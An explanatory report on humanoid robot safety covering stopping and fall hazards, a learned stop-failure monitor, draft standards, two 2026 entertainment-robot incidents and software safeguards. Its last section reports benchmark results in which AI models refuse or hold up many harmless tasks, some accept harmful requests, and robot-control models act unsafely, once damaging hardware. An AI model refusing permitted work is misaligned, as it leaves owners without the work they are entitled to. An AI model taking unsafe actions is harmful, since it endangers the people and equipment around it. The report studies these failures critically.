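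A person can keep walking toward the robot while it stops, so the usual separation formula requires about 1.8 m between the light curtain and the robot for a stopping time of 1.1 s, plus an allowance for someone reaching through the beams. The G1's cell is 1.5 m across on its shorter side, so a person walking through a light curtain at its edge could reach the robot before it stops. The robot therefore has to walk slowly near the open side or stay away from it. Ding and colleagues propose limiting its speed and the points it may walk to.

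These times come from one robot doing a single task, moving small cubes. Interrupting a robot that carries a heavy box could take longer, because the load shifts the robot's centre of mass and the load's momentum pulls it forward.

### Predicting whether the robot can stop

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, trained a neural network to predict when an emergency stop would fail. Their robot has two control programs. One performs the task. The other, the fallback controller, takes over when someone presses the emergency stop and is meant to bring the robot to an upright stance with both feet on the floor and its arms in a fixed position.

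A state x describes the robot at one instant, including its posture and how it is moving. Sun and colleagues define V(x) as the probability that the fallback controller, starting from x, reaches the final stance within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving past its limit. The safe-stoppable set then contains every state for which

V(x) ≥ α

where α is the required probability. With α = 0.99, a state belongs to the set if at least 99 of 100 stops from it would succeed. The set depends on the fallback controller, so a better controller makes it larger, and any software update to that controller means that engineers have to work out the set again.

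Nobody can calculate this set exactly for a robot with 29 joints, and finding its edge by experiment would mean letting an expensive robot fall repeatedly. Sun and colleagues therefore tested the stops in a simulator. They recorded a G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, walked to another place and put it down. Then they loaded individual moments from these recordings into the simulator, triggered the fallback controller and labelled each moment by whether the simulated robot stopped safely. The network learned from these labels to estimate V(x) for the robot's current state.

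The network learns little from most moments, because the outcome is obvious. Training therefore began with three recordings of the task and added three more each round, sampling the new ones most densely where the network had been making mistakes. With 54 recordings and 7,339 labelled moments, the network did nearly as well as one trained on 12,564 moments taken at regular intervals.

In those regular samples, stopping failed about 28 percent of the time. In most of these failures, the robot's legs stood still but its upper body hit something, because the fallback controller moved the arms to their final position without taking the conveyor into account. Stopping was risky while the robot was picking up or putting down objects, and comparatively safe during steady walking. An engineer could probably prevent many of these failures by giving the fallback controller information about nearby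 equipment, without improving the robot's balance.

The network can make two kinds of mistakes. It can miss a state from which stopping would fail, or it can raise a false alarm in a state from which stopping would succeed. The rows below come from networks with different training data, so small differences between them mean little:

| Test | Unsafe states missed | False alarms among safe states |
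|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 54 recordings | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| Simulation, most cautious setting | 0.6% | 38.0% |
| Simulation, floor with more grip than in training | 25.3% | 8.5% |
| Recordings from the physical G1 | 5.9% | 30.0% |

With a more cautious setting, the network catches nearly every unsafe state but also flags more than a third of the safe ones. A robot that stopped at each of these false alarms would get little work done, and its owner would be tempted to switch the monitor off.

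Floor grip had a surprisingly large effect. The network in that test missed 11.2 percent of the unsafe states on the floor used in training, and more than twice as many on the grippier floor. Sun and colleagues explain that a foot that slides a little uses up some of the robot's momentum, while a foot that grips firmly turns that momentum into tipping. The training had included too few falls of this kind for the network to recognise them. Changing the joints' damping and motor settings made hardly any difference.

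The hardware trial used five new recordings from a physical G1. An augmented-reality headset overlaid virtual equipment on the scene, so the robot could perform its task without solid objects to hit. But the labels for unsafe states again came from the simulator. The trial therefore shows that the network can handle sensor data from a real robot, but not that the robot would have stopped safely where the simulator indicated it would. Sun and colleagues left automatic stops triggered by the monitor to future work.

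### Why a learned probability is not yet a certificate

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99 percent of unsafe states meets the requirements of SIL 2. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade similar to a performance level, and SIL 2 has roughly the same role as PL d for industrial robots. The argument fails because a balance monitor works continuously, and the SIL 2 limit for continuous functions is on dangerous failures per hour. The 99 percent figure matches the rule for safety functions needed no more than once a year, which may fail one time in a hundred at SIL 2.

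Suppose that, without earlier intervention by the monitor, a stop command would come once in 100 working hours when the robot is in a state from which it cannot stop safely. A monitor that misses 0.62 percent of these states would fail dangerously 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, about 140 times the limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for a typical PL d function on an industrial robot.

The percentage also holds only for conditions like those in the test, as the results on the grippier floor showed. Worn relays fail at random, but a network that misjudges one posture on one type of floor will probably misjudge it every time, in every robot that runs it. And the 7,339 moments are not independent tests, since they come from 54 recordings and many are a fraction of a second apart.

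Three of the Siemens researchers worked on both papers. In the later one, Ding and colleagues argue more cautiously that a monitor of this kind can reduce the risk but cannot by itself support a certified failure rate. This seems right, because a monitor that catches most bad moments is a useful addition to a safety distance but doesn't justify removing the distance.

There is a case for changing the certificate instead. Prather and Keller argue that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance, because a robot can fall on a wet floor without any part of it having failed. How often it recovers depends on its posture, load and the surface. They would rather measure success rates under defined conditions. They point out that the car industry already has a standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. Under similar rules,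 a well-tested probability of recovery could become part of a robot's certificate. Regulators would first have to agree on the test conditions and an acceptable number of falls.

### Sitting, folding, wheels, ropes and empty floor

Until then, engineers try to reduce how much of the robot has to keep working during a stop. Agility, whose older Digit robots work behind barriers, presented Digit 5 in September 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses sensors and AI software to detect people, then stops or sits. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that it moves aside or stands still for a person at a distance and lowers itself if the person comes very close.

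Making the robot sit before its motors are switched off partly solves the problem. If the example robot lowers its centre of mass to 0.4 m, a later fall releases at most about 160 J instead of 550 J. A robot that sits firmly on the floor needs no power to stay there, so a safety circuit can then switch off the motors, as in an ordinary category 1 stop. But the battery, leg motors, balance software and sensors all have to work for the second or so it takes to sit down. The sensors also have to detect the person early enough, because someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m during a one-second descent.

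Digit 5 also has more energy to control. It weighs 129 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, and would release about 890 J if its centre of mass dropped by the same 0.7 m. A separate safety controller triggers the robot's responses, which protects against the main computer failing to notice a person, but the legs still have to lower the robot without tipping it over. The same limit applied to an earlier Digit. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists a safety controller for functions at PL d and a category 1 stop, and heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot has stopped without falling. The stop therefore depends on the balance software, whose safety rating a PL d controller cannot raise.

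Sitting down works well if the robot is in working order and stops because a person is approaching. It may not work at all if a knee is broken. A hijacker who controls the leg motors could also prevent it, unless the safety controller can take over the motors. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, told journalists that the computing hardware is part of a safety case the company is still building. Agility is about to go public and lost $140 million in 2025 on revenue of $1.8 million, so it has strong reasons to present the cage as obsolete.

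Neura has its 4NE1 fold inward. A robot that collapses over its own feet covers less floor than one that topples at full length, so fewer people are within reach of the fall. If motors pull the limbs in, the motors, power supply and software must still work after the fault that caused the stop. A designer could reduce this dependence by using a circuit that connects the motors' windings together, which makes many electric motors resist turning even without a battery and can slow a collapsing leg. The legs would still have to absorb most of the 550 J in a controlled way, with the joints bending in the right order, and resistance alone does not stop a robot that is already tipping sideways.

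A robot on a wheeled base does not need to balance if the base is wide enough and has three or more wheels. After a power cut only the brakes have to work, and springs can apply them. But braking too hard can tip the robot over. If the wheels reach 0.3 m from the centre and the centre of mass is 0.9 m up, the robot starts to tip forward when it slows at more than 9.81 × 0.3 / 0.9, or 3.3 m/s². Locked wheels on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6 slow it at 5.9 m/s². The designer has to limit the braking force or lower the centre of mass, and to include a box held at chest height when calculating the centre of mass.

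People can also push such a robot over. A horizontal push of about 260 N at a height of 0.9 m starts to tip it if the wheels don't roll, and an 80 kg man can push with about 470 N on linoleum. Even so, Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled ones. However, a wheeled robot can't climb stairs or step over a hose.

A rope from an overhead gantry catches a legged robot whatever its software does, as long as the rope, harness and beam hold and the hoist keeps the rope nearly tight. Prather and Keller suggest gantries for hazardous areas. If the example robot falls 30 cm before the rope catches it, and the rope then stretches 5 cm like a spring, the force peaks at about 11,000 N, fourteen times the robot's weight. With no slack, the peak would be only twice its weight. A gantry suits test areas and fixed workstations, where the robot stays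 under the beam, but it can't follow the robot through a warehouse.

The last option is to accept that the robot may fall and keep people out of the way. Prather and Keller illustrate this with a clear zone whose radius equals the robot's height, though they don't propose it as a rule. The zone stretches forward when the robot walks, because a moving robot falls further ahead. When someone enters the zone, the robot puts both feet down and takes a posture from which it would fall away from the person if it lost power.

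For a robot 1.8 m tall, the zone covers about 10 m². The sensors have to detect people well beyond it if the zone is to be empty before the robot might fall. A person walking towards the robot crosses the zone in only 1.1 s, about as long as the G1's slowest ordinary stop. The person can also keep walking after the robot has stopped, and a stationary robot can still fall. The clear zone therefore works only if the sensors detect everyone and people stay away, or if a fence surrounds the whole zone. Its advantage is that nothing inside the robot has to work at the moment of the fall.

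Keeping the distance may be hardest with a robot that looks human. Many of the fifty people who answered the study group's survey thought a humanlike appearance leads others to overestimate what a robot can do, including how well it moves and how much it notices. Someone who is careful around other things that might fall may well stand next to a humanoid that is walking with a heavy box.

Crowding is a commercial problem too. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet, that is about 19 m² per robot. A clear zone of 10 m² is smaller, but it moves with the robot and blocks whichever aisle the robot is in.

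### Standards for robots that can fall over

Buyers have no published standard for comparing these designs. Prather and Keller identify stability as the biggest technical and safety obstacle to using humanoids around people. Existing standards direct manufacturers to avoid instability, which makes sense for a four-wheeled cart but cannot apply literally to a machine that can fall whenever a step fails. Some also require that a stop create no new hazards, but a humanoid may have to swing an arm or take a step to stop. Prather and Keller also report that no one has worked out the contact limits used for collaborative arms for humanoids.

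Prather and Keller recommend starting with tests. A robot might stand on a slope while someone pushes it, walk over uneven ground, carry loads of different weights or hand an object to a person, and testers would record the largest push it withstood and how often it fell. They would also knock the robot over on purpose and check whether it fell in the intended direction. Prather and Keller admit that nobody can write a test for every combination of task, floor and disturbance, and that nobody has shown that a robot which passes will do as well at work. They therefore also want rules for the controller that would require the robot to continuously predict its stability and change its plan when the margin became too small.

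They would have ASTM write the test methods, IEEE define the measures of performance, and ISO set the safety limits. In the meantime, they don't want the lack of standards to block all use of humanoids near people, because writing good rules also takes experience with these robots.

ISO has begun work on ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. The standard will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots. Agility, one of the companies the standard will regulate, proposed it, as Automation World reports, and still contributes to it. Manufacturers normally help to write ISO standards because they have much of the expertise, but their involvement is a reason to look closely at what the final text says about falls.

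The standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It doesn't cover robots in homes, hospitals or military use, or robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely, even though a remotely controlled humanoid falls just as hard when it loses power. For personal care robots, ISO 13482 requires sufficient stability and refers to tests for wheelchairs, but Prather and Keller point out that these tests don't address machines that balance themselves. Part 1 of the new standard covers only the robot. Part 2 is to cover its installation in a workplace, where engineers have to decide how much floor to keep clear.

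In June 2026 ISO's text was a committee draft, the stage at which national committees comment before a wider vote. TecnoAndroid reported in September that the committee review was still under way and that 89 member countries would vote afterwards. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from Novanta, a component maker in the working group, gives a three-year development timetable starting in July 2025, which agrees with the ISO panel's target of mid-2028. The Robot Report writes that Aaron Prather, who led the IEEE study group, expected the standards work to take 18 to 36 months after the group's report appeared in September 2025, so mid-2028 is towards the end of his range. A project to adopt ISO's text as a European standard began in January 2026.

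Agility plans to deliver Digit 5 to its first customers in the first half of 2027 and to put it on general sale by the end of that year. If both timetables hold, the robot will be on the market for at least six months before the standard for it exists. A factory that removes its barriers in that period will have to rely on Agility's own evidence that the robot can sit down in time. It should ask how often the robot has fallen in tests, on which floors and with what load.

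## Overpowering a robot that has not stopped

If a robot's stop control fails, or nobody can find it, the people nearby have only their own strength and whatever is in the room. Their chances of overpowering the robot depend mainly on its weight and the space around it. Two accidents with entertainment robots in 2026 give some idea of what happens when people have to step in.

### Three employees and a dancing robot

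A video of a humanoid robot dancing among the tables of a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, spread in March 2026. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) dates the incident to a few weeks before 18 March. It cites an employee who told The Mercury News that the robot had been greeting guests as usual until someone accidentally started a more vigorous dance. The company gave a different but compatible explanation. It said that a guest had asked for the robot to come closer to the table, and that the limited space affected its movements (Min, 2026, *Dancing robot performance goes awry, sending plates and chopsticks flying*).

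The robot's hands struck the table and sent chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee struggled to pull it away and two more came to help, but the robot kept marching in place while they held it, according to Fox LA's *'Unstoppable' dancing robot causes chaos at California restaurant*. Ngo writes that the first employee held the robot from behind while trying to open its control app, and that all three had to duck repeatedly under its arms. The American Bazaar adds that they pulled it away from the tables by a strap on its neck. The robot carried on for another minute after hitting the table, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*. It froze mid-move when staff deactivated it. The employee said the only consequence was spilled sauce.

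Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control". The robot was plausibly not malfunctioning, because it was performing a preprogrammed dance that somebody had started. But the claim that it was under control is hard to accept, since three people next to it needed about a minute to stop it.

The robot in Cupertino was apparently an X2 from the Chinese maker AgiBot, according to The American Bazaar, which credits TechCrunch, but the identification is unconfirmed. The X2 is 1.31 m tall and weighs about 35 kg, or 39 kg in the Ultra version, according to AgiBot's user manual. To trigger its emergency stop, an operator presses three buttons on a game controller at once, or taps a button in the app and then confirms. All the joints then go limp and the robot collapses. The robot in Cupertino froze upright, so if it was an X2, the staff probably did not use the emergency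 stop. They may have ended the dance in the app or switched to a mode in which the X2 locks its joints in place.

The manual also prohibits people from intervening by hand while the robot is moving. They can make adjustments only after it has stopped completely and is off. This is sensible for normal use, but it leaves staff without instructions for when the robot does not stop.

### A kick in Xinjiang

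On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts moves in front of children at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China, spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach. He doubled over in pain but was not seriously hurt. According to the AI Incident Database, the robot was probably a Unitree G1, and there were no clear barriers between it and the children.

After the kick, the robot briefly lost its balance, took a few steps back and continued its routine, according to Enikos.gr's *Βίντεο*, which relays a New York Post report. *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (Zwiezen, 2026) reports that the boy's mother said staff were "slow to react". The parents also complained that employees had been operating the robot and gave no help afterwards, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) from RT en Español, a Russian state outlet. The show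 ended after the incident. The cause remains unknown, so the kick may have been an operator's mistake, a fault or a dance step with a child in the way.

OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an automatically generated summary of press reports, describes another such case from that year, in which a robot hit a child in the face with its arm in a shopping mall and continued dancing.

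The force of the kick can only be estimated. If the leg had an effective mass of 3 kg and moved at 4 m/s, the spring model behind the industrial contact limits predicts about 650 N on the abdomen of a 20 kg child. The limit for a brief impact on an adult's abdomen is 220 N.

No attendant could have stopped the first kick in Xinjiang. At 4 m/s, a foot travels 80 cm in a fifth of a second, which is less time than most people need to react. Faster staff could at best have prevented a second kick. Only distance protects people from the first blow, though physical force can end movement that continues for a while, like the dance in Cupertino.

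### How hard a robot can push

The grip of their feet on the floor limits how hard a person and a robot can push each other. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, a 35 kg robot slides at about 206 N, while a 75 kg person can push back with 441 N. On a more slippery floor both forces fall by the same proportion, so the heavier side still wins if both have equally good soles, though a spill under its feet could let the lighter side win.

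A robot would rarely reach even this limit. When it pushes someone, the reaction tends to tip it backwards, so it has to lean forward until its weight balances the push. For a push of 206 N at a height of 0.9 m, its centre of mass would have to be 0.54 m in front of its feet, which is nearly the height of the X2's centre of mass when it stands upright. If its centre of mass is only 10 cm ahead of its heels, it tips when it pushes with about 38 N. A person also has to lean this way to push hard, but can easily brace one foot far behind the other.

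So one adult should be able to push a 35 kg robot across a room, and the staff in Cupertino did pull theirs away from the tables. The first employee probably struggled because she was holding a phone in one hand and the robot's arms were swinging near her head. The balance software also makes the robot harder to pull. AgiBot writes that in walking mode the X2 keeps its balance under moderate outside forces, which it can do by taking a step.

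Pulling upwards as well as backwards helps, because every 100 N of upward pull reduces the robot's grip on the floor by 60 N and increases the person's by the same amount. With 100 N of upward pull, the limit falls to 146 N for the 35 kg robot and rises to 501 N for the 75 kg person. A strap or handle high on the robot's back is therefore more useful than one at its waist.

| Robot | Mass | Push before its feet slide | 75 kg people needed to outpush it | People needed to lift it at 25 kg each |
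|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2 (AgiBot) | 35 kg | 206 N | 1 | 2 |
| H2 Plus (Unitree) | 70 kg | 412 N | 1, barely | 3 |
| Example humanoid | 80 kg | 471 N | 2 | 4 |
| Digit 5 (Agility) | 129 kg | 759 N | 2 | 6 |

A humanoid with good hands can hold on to a door frame, and then how hard it is to move depends on the strength of its joints rather than on friction.

### Holding and lifting it

Once two people lift a 35 kg robot off the floor, it can no longer walk or push against the ground. It can still move its arms, because each shoulder motor turns the arm against the torso, not the floor. If the torso were free to turn, it would rotate the other way and absorb part of the movement. By holding the torso still, the people lifting the robot give the arm a firm base to push against.

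A joint that delivers 100 N·m of torque pushes with 250 N at a point 0.4 m from its axis, so a person gripping the limb there needs 250 N to hold it still. At 0.2 m, they need 500 N. Holding a limb takes the least force near its end, but the end also moves fastest and is hardest to catch.

AgiBot gives a peak torque of 120 N·m for the X2, equivalent to a force of 300 N at 0.4 m from the joint. It does not state which joint reaches this torque, but it is probably one in the legs. The arm can carry at most 3 kg, and only in certain postures, which suggests that the shoulder is much weaker. A strong adult might therefore be able to hold one of the robot's arms. But the robot has four limbs, so if three people held one each, it could still hit them with the fourth.

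The arms can hurt people even if their motors are fairly weak, because a moving arm carries energy. A hand that sweeps through 0.8 m in half a second moves at 1.6 m/s. By the spring model, a hand with an effective mass of 1 kg would hit a forehead at that speed with a force of about 560 N, more than four times the industrial limit.

People can also push a light robot over. The X2's centre of mass is perhaps 0.65 m above the floor, so a fall that lowers it to 0.15 m releases about 170 J, which can hurt a guest if the robot lands on them. The robot may still be dangerous after it falls, because the motors can keep moving the limbs. But it can hardly follow anyone until it gets up, so bystanders can step back.

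None of this works well with a heavy robot. The strongest leg joint of the H2 Plus delivers 360 N·m, or 900 N at 0.4 m, slightly more than two 75 kg people can push on that floor. Four people might carry an 80 kg robot that lies still, but they could hardly hold it while its legs kick, and if they tip it over, its fall releases about 550 J. A robot with a stable base is also hard to tip over. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics of its wheeled robots low in the base, and Mint quotes the company's co-founder as saying that the robot "will not fall". This protects people standing next to the robot in normal operation, but it also makes the robot harder for a person in trouble to topple.

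When a heavy robot won't stop, the sensible response is usually to get people away from it and close a door. It can't fly over obstacles, and its battery will run down. Force makes sense mainly if the robot is holding someone or if someone can't get out of its way. In that case, putting a table or chair between the robot and the person may help more than having another person join in, although nobody seems to have tested this.

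### Ropes, switches and attendants

Laboratories avoid such struggles by attaching the robot to something stronger than people. In the start-up procedure in the X2's manual, the robot hangs from a gantry (a frame with a hoist) with its feet off the floor. The operator switches it on, lowers it until its soles touch the ground and unhooks it only when it balances on its own. AgiBot also recommends using a protective frame whenever someone triggers the emergency stop.

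A laboratory can leave the hoist rope attached during experiments. If the robot misbehaves, the operator raises the hoist until the robot's feet leave the floor, which takes about 343 N for a 35 kg robot. Everyone stays out of reach of the limbs until the power is off. This spares two employees from having to lift the robot within range of its arms. The frame and the ring on the robot's back must withstand a sudden jerk.

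A tether fixed to the floor is cheaper and suits a stage better. It keeps the robot from walking into the audience, but it doesn't hold the robot up or stop its arms. The audience has to stay at least the tether's length plus the robot's height away from the anchor, in case the robot falls outwards. For the X2 on a one-metre tether, that is about 2.3 m. A tether can also trip a robot that turns on the spot, and a robot with capable hands might unhook it.

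A visible off switch on the robot helps whoever is nearest. Jacobs reports in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* that one viewer of the Cupertino video asked why there was no "big red power off button on its back". The X2 does have a power button there, on the battery. To switch the robot off, someone has to press the button briefly and then hold it down for about five seconds, which is a long time to stay behind a robot that is still dancing. Lenovo's *Overview of DaystarBot* lists an emergency stop button on the body of that legged robot. Anyone who uses such a switch on a humanoid should expect the robot to fall.

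An attendant can stop the robot from outside its reach if that is their only job. The attendant should keep the controller in hand, be able to press the button combination without looking, and have practised the stop with the robot on a hoist. Someone else should watch the crowd, since one person can't watch both. The attendant also needs to check the controller's battery, because AgiBot warns that a low charge can prevent a change of mode. The staff at Haidilao were there to serve food. Most accounts mention them using a phone, but The Daily Beast describes them fumbling with a remote control. In AgiBot's system the controller takes priority over the app, so two people who try to help with different devices may interfere with each other.

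Keeping the floor around the robot clear gives the attendant time to stop it. AgiBot recommends keeping people at least one metre from the X2, which is beyond its arm's reach of 44 to 56 cm but leaves little margin for error. If the robot walks at the recommended 0.8 m/s and the attendant takes one second to press the buttons, the robot covers 0.8 m before its joints go limp. It may then fall across another 1.31 m, its full length, so bystanders would need to be about 2.1 m away. At the top speed of 1.8 m/s given in AgiBot's *Robot Specifications*, they would need to be 3.1 m away.

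Few restaurants have that much room between tables. Ngo reports that Haidilao has since moved the robot near the entrance, away from the hot soup, though every guest has to walk past it. ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) reports that the robot dances more slowly.

### How emergency crews deal with driverless cars

Police officers and firefighters already deal with driverless taxis, which weigh around two tonnes, too much for any group of people to hold back. The rules for handling them therefore rely on information and communication instead of strength. California has developed such rules further than most places.

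The state's Department of Motor Vehicles requires any company seeking a permit for driverless cars to give local emergency services an interaction plan. The plan explains how to reach a remote operator, tell whether the car is driving itself, switch off the automated system if possible, and get the car off the road. Most driverless taxis still have a steering wheel and pedals, so an officer can drive one away once the automated system is off.

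These plans did not prevent trouble. San Francisco's transport agencies told a state regulator that in January 2023 a car belonging to the company Cruise drove into a fire scene and towards the hoses. Firefighters had to improvise, as the employees in Cupertino had, and could not stop the car until they smashed one of its front windows.

In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' suspension order, the Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7 mph. Pulling over was meant to make the situation safer, but the software had not detected where she was.

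California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024 in response to the conflicts with emergency services. Since July 2026, companies have had to maintain a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and equip each driverless car with a two-way voice link, so that an officer standing beside it can talk to a remote operator. Officials can also send an emergency geofencing message, which gives the company two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid a marked area.

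All of this depends on remote staff, who may not have time to respond when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars run by Waymo stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked junctions. Waymo said afterwards that the cars had sent so many requests for confirmation at the same time that its staff fell behind.

### What could carry over to humanoids

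The interaction plan would be the easiest part to copy. A single page for each model could show where the power switch is, whether the robot falls when it is switched off, where to hold it and how to free a trapped person. Fire crews could learn this before they encounter the robot, and a restaurant could hang the page on the wall. The X2's manual contains much of this information, but it is spread over nearly a hundred pages, too many to consult in an emergency.

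The voice link would work for robots that a company rents out and supervises, as taxi companies do with their cars. A restaurant or family that buys a humanoid outright may have no remote operator to call. The maker could provide one, but its staff would then need the power to stop a robot in somebody's home, and a hijacker with the same access could control many robots at once. Printing a phone number and serial number in large type on the robot's back carries less risk, and the police would at least know whom to ask.

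An order to keep out of an area makes sense for robots that deliver parcels in the street. Inside a building, where satellite positioning is poor, it would be simpler to order every robot on a floor to sit down and stay there. But two minutes, the length of the whole video from Cupertino, is far too long to wait for help against a robot that has hold of someone.

A humanoid without power is harder to move than a car in one respect. It goes limp and has no wheels or driver's seat, so people have to carry it. This is not very difficult with a 35 kg robot, but for a 129 kg robot, a warehouse would need a trolley and a hoist nearby, particularly if the robot has fallen on somebody.

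The accident in October 2023 suggests that a humanoid should also stay still after hitting a person or falling, until someone nearby has checked that nobody is caught under it or in its grip. It should not step aside, get up or resume its routine on its own. The robot in Xinjiang went on with its routine in front of the other children. The X2's function for getting up after a fall is a reasonable start, because it requires the user to confirm first that there is enough space around the robot.

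## What software safeguards add and where they fail

Software that recognised the boy in Xinjiang might have stopped the robot before it kicked him. Makers are building such safeguards in four layers: a model refuses harmful instructions, a checker filters planned actions, a monitor watches for people nearby, and the maker's staff supervise the robot remotely.

### What only software can judge

A force limit is the same whether the robot holds a sponge or a knife, and whether the pan it carries is empty or full of boiling soup. The joint sensors may register the soup's weight, but they can't measure its temperature.

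The danger may come from an object near the robot. *EMBGuard* (2026), a study of safeguards for robots that plan their own actions, gives the example of a robot about to wipe a sink that has an electric blender in it. Wiping is slow and takes little force, so the robot would stay within every contact limit. To avoid an accident, it has to recognise the blender, know that it is electrical and move it to the countertop before wiping.

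### Refusing harmful instructions

Many newer robots interpret instructions with a vision-language model, which learns from text and images. Early models in this role rejected only 5 to 10 percent of the hazardous instructions in SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test with 750 simulated household tasks, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

A year later, recognising danger in a written description was no longer the main difficulty. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 with ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark. They based its 319 written scenarios and 287 short artificial videos on US hospital reports of real injuries, such as one about a three-year-old with his grandmother's pill in his mouth. Five people judged each scenario and video to establish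 the correct answers.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3 percent of the time on average. The top models scored only 74 percent at judging how an action would change the risk. They also did worse with videos, with a gap of 40 percent for GPT-5 and 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. Smaller models, which can run on the robot without an internet connection, were generally weaker.

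Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested newer models on 1,632 decisions. Some tasks show a single image, and others a sequence of two to eight images from a job in progress. The model can proceed, refuse, ask a question or proceed with precautions. In the sequences it can also correct a failure or call for human help. An answer is completely right only if the model chooses the right kind of response, identifies the hazard and proposes a workable action. The table gives the result for single images first and then for sequences:

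| Model | Completely right | Harmful requests accepted | Harmless tasks refused, questioned or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% / 61.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 49.2% / 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% / 57.2% | 0.4% / 1.3% | 41.7% / 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% / 52.8% | 0.0% / 2.5% | 47.0% / 31.6% |
| RoboBrain 2.0 7B, made for robots | 19.6% / 9.6% | 24.8% / 83.5% | 26.1% / 1.8% |

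The three general models almost never agreed outright to a harmful request. However, judging by the percentages, the sequences contained only 79 such requests, so a model that scored zero could still have a true rate of up to 3.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The measure also counts only unconditional agreement, so it would not count a model that agreed to do something harmful with precautions.

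These models more often made the opposite mistake of hesitating over harmless tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for about half of the harmless tasks in the single images, and an owner whose robot hesitates that often will look for a way to switch the safeguard off. Training can make this worse. When Cui and colleagues trained a small model on their own examples, it went from accepting 78.5 percent of harmful requests in the sequences to accepting none, but the share of harmless tasks it held up rose from 10.5 to 71.9 percent.

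Recognising a hazard doesn't guarantee a safe response either. When GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response and named the right hazard in sequences that called for precautions, it still failed to propose suitable handling 27.1 percent of the time.

Some makers also give the model a written list of rules, called a "robot constitution". The wording seems to matter little. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 92 percent on injury scenarios when given Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and 90 to 93 percent with several lists that Google's Gemini generated.

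Refusals help most against thoughtless instructions and malicious users who have no control over the software. An owner who dislikes refusals can install a model that rarely refuses, such as RoboBrain, which is open source and accepted five in six harmful requests in the sequences.

### Filtering planned actions

A software checker can catch a dangerous step in an otherwise harmless task. Before each action, it compares the state of the room with a rule, such as "no electrical appliance may be in the sink when the robot wipes it". If the rule is not met, the checker blocks the action or makes the robot deal with the hazard first. Engineers can write such rules in formal logic, which a short program can test and a person can read.

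Blocking alone is often a poor solution. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that such filters stop explicit hazards but also end the task. A robot that stops halfway through cooking may leave a pan on a hot stove. The alternative is to have the model reason about hazards as it plans. In IS-Bench, a set of 161 simulated household scenarios, this improved safety but reduced the number of tasks the robots completed.

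Rules about named actions also work only if the robot's plan lists those actions. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands, so there may be no step called "wipe the sink" to check. Software can still calculate where the arm will be in the next second and reject any path that comes too close to a person. But this check, like a force limit, doesn't account for what the robot is holding unless other software identifies the object.

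Models that do their tasks well still need this check. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI for physical machines, reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks simulated robot movements against safety rules. Models that completed more than 90 percent of their tabletop tasks behaved unsafely in 18 to 28 percent of the attempts. The review also describes another evaluation, in which researchers ended their tests on a real robot after a model's unsafe actions damaged hardware.

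Some limits are easier to enforce with a sensor than with a model. Jindal and colleagues told models what a robot could do, for example that it could lift at most 10 kg with each arm, and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models chose at least one forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. A model given extra training on just 200 examples did so less often than any of the major models. A scale in the robot's wrist is still more reliable than a model guessing an object's weight from a photograph.

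### Watching for people nearby

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new planning model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. This is the developer's own result. The automatic restart differs from factory practice, which requires a manual reset.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits safety-critical uses of the model it documents, including any in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A developer may use the model as an additional safeguard, but a robot strong enough to hurt people also needs a safeguard that works without the model.

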